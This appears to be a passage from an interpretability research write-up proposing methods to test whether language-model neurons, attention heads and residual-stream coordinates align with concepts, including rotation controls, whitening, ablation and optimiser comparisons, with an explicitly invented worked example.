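The carriers also affect the model's predictions. For 16 constructs whose grammar fixes a later token, zeroing the carriers raised the loss at that token by a median of 0.40 nats (the usual unit of a language model's loss) more than zeroing random sets of the same size did. For "try", the difference was 5.95 nats. For eight of the 16 constructs, zeroing the carriers raised the loss more than zeroing any of 320 random sets did.

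### From profiles to coverage

These profiles do not yet measure coverage or polysemanticity. The rule always selects the top 5 per cent of neurons, so every construct has 7,373 carriers, and a list of them does not show whether any neuron detects the construct well. The rule also fixes the average number of carrier sets per neuron at 8.45 (5 per cent of 169 constructs). The average would be the same in the residual stream, even if residual coordinates were far more polysemantic.

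Agreement between the two draws isn't evidence for the stored basis either, because the cosine between the two profiles, before rescaling by each neuron's spread, is the same in every rotated basis. The share of a profile's squared length in its largest 5 per cent of entries does depend on the basis. In the profile of "for", this share was 0.39 in the untrained model and 0.51 at the end of pretraining. It would be about 0.28 in a randomly rotated profile from one layer, but Wilam's figures pool all 24 layers, so they are not directly comparable.

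The test therefore needs a score for each unit, such as the AUC for telling set A from a mixture of set B and prompts about other constructs. Including the other constructs prevents a unit that responds to all Python statements from counting as a detector of each one. Researchers should choose the best unit on half of the code shapes and score it on the other half, so that a unit that responds to only one shape does not pass. A construct counts as covered if the score on the second half is at least, say, 0.95.

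Researchers can use the same scores to measure polysemanticity by recording whether each unit that detects at least one concept also detects an unrelated one. They should decide which concepts are related before looking at the results. In Wilam's data, for example, the statement "del" shared many carriers with the function "delattr", which does a similar job, so a unit that responded to both would not be mixing unrelated concepts. Checking the strongest activations on set C also helps, since a unit can have a high AUC and still respond most strongly to something else.

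To test explanation coverage, researchers could run the same automated describer on a random sample of a few hundred units from each place. They should give it examples from the same part of each unit's activation range, and do the same for units from the rotated basis. Otherwise, a high score might only show that the describer is good at finding themes in text.

### Reading attention and the residual stream

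Wilam did not profile attention outputs or the residual stream, but the prompts need little change for either. The word is usually the same in sets A and B, so its embedding mostly cancels out of the residual stream's profile. The earlier context distinguishes a loop from a comment, and attention has to bring that context to the word's position. Wilam recorded the residual stream for 164 constructs but used it only for the probes.

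The arithmetic is harder to adapt, because the result of dividing each coordinate by its own spread depends on the basis. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have spreads of 10 and 1 on ordinary code, and a concept shifts them by 5 and 2. The table shows the effect of the rotation from the earlier examples.

| | Stored basis | Rotated basis |
|---|---|---|
| Shift due to the concept | (5, 2) | (4.6, −2.8) |
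| Ordinary spread | (10, 1) | (6.1, 8.0) |
| Shift in units of that spread | (0.5, 2.0) | (0.76, −0.35) |

The best stored coordinate moves by 2.0 spreads, and the best rotated one by only 0.76. The stored basis looks much better only because it confines the large variation to one coordinate. An outlier dimension would have this effect on the whole residual stream. Rescaling the stored coordinates before rotating them removes most of the advantage. The rotation then changes the shift from (0.5, 2.0) to (1.9, 0.8), so the best stored coordinate moves by 2.0 spreads and the best rotated one by 1.9.

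Rescaling is not enough when coordinates vary together. In the late layers of GPT-2 XL, for example, de Varda and colleagues found that all residual coordinates moved in the same direction along one shared axis. A stricter method is whitening, which makes ordinary variation equal in every direction:

$$\tilde{x} = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations on set C. Whitening also solves a problem specific to attention heads. Any invertible matrix $S$ can mix a head's coordinates without changing the model, so rotations cover only some of the equivalent versions. After whitening, two such versions differ by

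$$O = (S\Sigma S^\top)^{-1/2}\,S\,\Sigma^{1/2}, \qquad OO^\top = I$$

which is a rotation (or a rotation with a reflection). Random rotations of the whitened head output therefore sample from all the equivalent versions.

Whitening has two drawbacks. It slightly mixes the stored coordinates with one another, and it needs far more tokens than there are coordinates, which is demanding for a layer with 14,336 neurons. It makes sense to run both comparisons, one between rescaled coordinates and rotated rescaled ones, and the other between whitened coordinates and rotated whitened ones. An advantage that appears in both is unlikely to come from a few dominant directions.

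A few choices about where to read also matter:

- **Rotations.** For head outputs, each head needs its own rotation, because heads are definite units. For the other places, the rotation should cover the whole layer.
- **Layers.** Researchers should fix a few depths in advance and compare all components at those depths. In Wilam's data, leaving out the last layer changed which layer responded most for 41 per cent of constructs, so choosing the best layer afterwards would be unreliable.
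- **First tokens.** The first token of a text often has enormous activations, and de Varda and colleagues excluded it. Wilam's shortest prompts have two tokens, so some constructs may come too close to the start.
- **Concepts.** Python grammar may not suit attention heads. A second list should contain operations, such as repeating a variable name or finding the bracket that is still open, and researchers should use both lists for every component.

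### Matching the number of units

A larger part of the model has more chances to contain a good detector. Suppose a unit that has nothing to do with a concept still passes the test with probability $p$. If a concept counts as covered when any of $n$ independent units passes, the probability of covering it by chance is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000, the results for Llama 3.1 8B would be:

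| Units searched | False matches per concept | Concepts covered by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (one head) | 0.01 | 1% |
| 4,096 (residual stream, one layer) | 0.41 | 34% |
| 14,336 (MLP activations, one layer) | 1.43 | 76% |
| 458,752 (all MLP activations) | 46 | nearly 100% |

A study could therefore find that MLP activations cover more than twice as many concepts as the residual stream, even if neither had any real detectors. Equal coverage would also be misleading. If $c$ is the coverage expected by chance and $o$ is the observed coverage, the share of concepts with a real detector is about $(o-c)/(1-c)$. If observed coverage were 80 per cent for both, about 16 per cent of concepts would have a real detector in the MLP activations and about 70 per cent in the residual stream.

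One remedy is a stricter threshold for larger sets. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which looks for concept neurons in models of tabular data, uses a Bonferroni correction. This divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so it can reject real detectors. Scoring the chosen unit on new prompts, as in the procedure above, removes most chance matches without this risk. But a larger set is still more likely to include an unusually good direction, or a unit that tracks a confound present in both halves of the prompts.

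The simplest solution is to search a random sample of 4,096 of the 14,336 neurons, repeat this with many samples and average the results. This compares equal numbers of units but doesn't measure the whole layer's coverage. If a layer has exactly one neuron for a concept, each sample has only a 29 per cent chance of including it. Researchers should therefore also report the whole layer's coverage, alongside the coverage of made-up concepts that consist of unrelated code shapes. Comparing the two also accounts for correlations between units, which the formula leaves out.

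Comparing stored and rotated coordinates in the same place requires no correction for the number of units, because both bases have the same number. The difference between the two bases is the best main result for the test. Counts of meanings per unit are also less affected by the number of units. With 200 concepts on the list, the average unit would have only 0.02 false matches.

### Controls

Set B controls for the form of the word, so it can show that a unit doesn't respond to "for" in a comment, but not that the unit would respond to the same meaning in a different word. Wilam's prompts allow a partial test, because the model has separate tokens for an indented "for" and one at the start of a line. The carriers for these two tokens overlapped by 0.49, while those for "for" in a loop and in a comprehension (a compact way to build a list) overlapped by only about 0.25. A test on ordinary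 language should include several synonyms for each concept, as well as words with a second sense. The matched comparison of MLP neurons and residual coordinates by Nalagatla and colleagues used isolated words, so it could not separate form from meaning.

Researchers should run the whole procedure on an untrained copy of each model too, since text alone can make units look meaningful. De Varda and colleagues found that, in pairs of Pythia models, the stored basis's average advantage in matching coordinates grew from 0.003 before training to 0.014 at the end. Most of the increase came after about 30,000 steps, so a test on a briefly trained model could miss the effect.

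For the rotation control, de Varda and colleagues averaged results over ten random rotations and also tried partial rotations, which *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) introduced for image classifiers. If the stored basis is special, the score should fall steadily as the coordinates rotate away from it, and a steady fall is less likely to happen by accident than a single difference. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs should not change the score as long as the test accepts detectors of either sign, so this is a good check for programming errors.

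The effects in the residual stream may be small. De Varda and colleagues found that the stored coordinates' advantage in correlation with linguistic properties ranged from 0.018 for grammar to 0.054 for sensory ratings of words. A test that includes the best possible rotation, as theirs did, would also show how far the stored coordinates are from the best available ones.

Finally, ablation tests whether the model uses the units that the search names. The same operation has to work in every basis. For a unit that reads along a direction $q$ of length one, researchers can replace its value with its average $m$:

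$$x' = x - (q^\top x - m)\,q$$

For a stored coordinate, $q$ is 1 at that coordinate and 0 elsewhere. If the search used rescaled activations, the ablation should be done in the rescaled space and the rescaling then undone. The reported result should be the extra loss on the concept minus the extra loss on ordinary text.

Comparing the units a search finds with random units is necessary but not sufficient. In Wilam's experiment, a few random sets happened to include neurons that the model relied on heavily, and in the residual stream a random set might include an outlier dimension. The random units should therefore have a similar spread to the ones the search found. A more demanding comparison is with the units that the same search finds in a rotated basis. If removing the rotated units does equal damage, the stored units have no special causal role.

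### Models and seeds

To separate the everywhere hypothesis from the optimiser hypothesis, researchers need to train the same model with different optimisers. Singh sorts the common ones by whether they depend on the basis:

| Depends on the basis | Ignores the basis |
|---|---|
| Adam | gradient descent, with or without momentum |
| RMSProp | scalar-Adam |
| signSGD and Lion | Muon |
| Adafactor | Shampoo |

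Scalar-Adam is the most useful contrast. It works like Adam but divides all the updates by one shared number instead of scaling each weight separately. Singh also tried intermediate versions on the problem of recovering a matrix from a few measurements, and the results moved steadily from Adam's to scalar-Adam's. If the optimiser hypothesis is right, the advantage of residual coordinates should shrink just as gradually. Scalar-Adam may train a language model slowly, so the comparison should be between models with equal loss, not equal numbers of steps.

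The normalisation should have a single gain for all coordinates. With one gain per coordinate, even gradient descent depends on the basis, because each gain is a separate weight attached to a stored coordinate. A second set of models with separate gains would show how much they add to this dependence. The models released by Park and colleagues are useful for a larger-scale check, but the full outlier-free recipe changes more than the optimiser.

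The smallest version of the experiment takes little compute. In their comparison of Adam and SGD on children's stories, Caples and Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter model with Adam in under 15 minutes on one H100 graphics processor. An SGD run with 16 times as many steps would take roughly four hours. A model this small represents few concepts, and results from the larger Pythia models suggest that any alignment may take time to develop. If the Adam models have no advantage in the residual stream, researchers should train larger ones before drawing conclusions.

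Each condition needs several random seeds, and the unit of analysis should be the trained model. Two hundred concepts in one model share the same coordinates, so they are not 200 independent experiments. If either sign is equally likely, a gap that is positive in all six of six models has a two-sided probability of $2/2^6$, or 3 per cent. With five models, the probability is 6 per cent.

Before looking at the results, researchers should also state how small a gap counts as no gap. The following results would then refute each hypothesis, provided that stored MLP neurons clearly beat rotated ones:

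| Hypothesis | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Everywhere | no gap in head outputs or the residual stream of any well-trained model |
| Nonlinearity | a clear gap in ordinary head outputs or the residual stream, after both rescaling and whitening |
| Optimiser | no gap in the residual stream with Adam, or an equally large gap with scalar-Adam |

If the gap shrinks under scalar-Adam but doesn't disappear, the optimiser is only one cause. A model with elementwise gates on its head outputs would also test the nonlinearity hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the gates should create a gap there under either optimiser.

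### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose researchers train six models with Adam and six with scalar-Adam, all to the same loss and with a single gain in each normalisation. The residual stream and the stacked head outputs each have 1,024 coordinates per layer. The MLP has 4,096 neurons, and the researchers repeatedly draw samples of 1,024 from them. They test 200 concepts in one middle layer and decide in advance to treat a gap of up to 3 percentage points in either direction as no gap. The table gives the percentage of concepts covered, averaged over the six models in each group. Rescaling and whitening give similar results.

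| Training and basis | MLP activations | Head outputs | Residual coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, stored | 41 | 13 | 17 |
| Adam, rotated | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Scalar-Adam, stored | 38 | 7 | 7 |
| Scalar-Adam, rotated | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Untrained, stored | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Untrained, rotated | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The MLP gap is 35 points with Adam and 32 with scalar-Adam, so the test can detect an advantage where all three hypotheses predict one. The six gaps in the Adam models' residual streams range from 8 to 12 points and average 10. The gap in the head outputs is smaller, averaging 6 points, but is also positive in every model. Neither the residual stream nor the head outputs have an elementwise nonlinearity, so these results refute the nonlinearity hypothesis.

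With scalar-Adam, the gaps in the residual stream are −2, −1, −1, 1, 1 and 2 points. Their average is zero, with a 95 per cent interval of about ±1.6 points, which is within the margin the researchers set. The results for the head outputs are similar. These results refute the everywhere hypothesis, leaving only the optimiser hypothesis.

The ablation results are consistent with this. In the Adam models, removing the named residual coordinates raises the loss on their concepts by 0.12 nats more than on ordinary text. For the coordinates that the search named in the rotated basis, the difference is only 0.03 nats.

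The MLP finding on coverage carries over to attention outputs and the residual stream only weakly, and only in models trained with Adam. The stored basis adds 10 points of coverage in the residual stream, compared with 35 in the MLP. In the Adam models, 48 per cent of the MLP neurons that detect at least one concept also detect an unrelated one. Among residual coordinates that detect at least one concept, the figure is 83 per cent in the stored basis and 86 per cent in a rotated one. Polysemanticity is therefore common in both the MLP and the residual stream, but in the residual stream it is about as common in the stored basis as in an arbitrary one.

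If the scalar-Adam models had kept the gaps of 10 and 6 points, the experiment would have refuted the optimiser hypothesis but not the everywhere hypothesis. If neither optimiser had produced a gap outside the MLP, it would have refuted all but the nonlinearity hypothesis.
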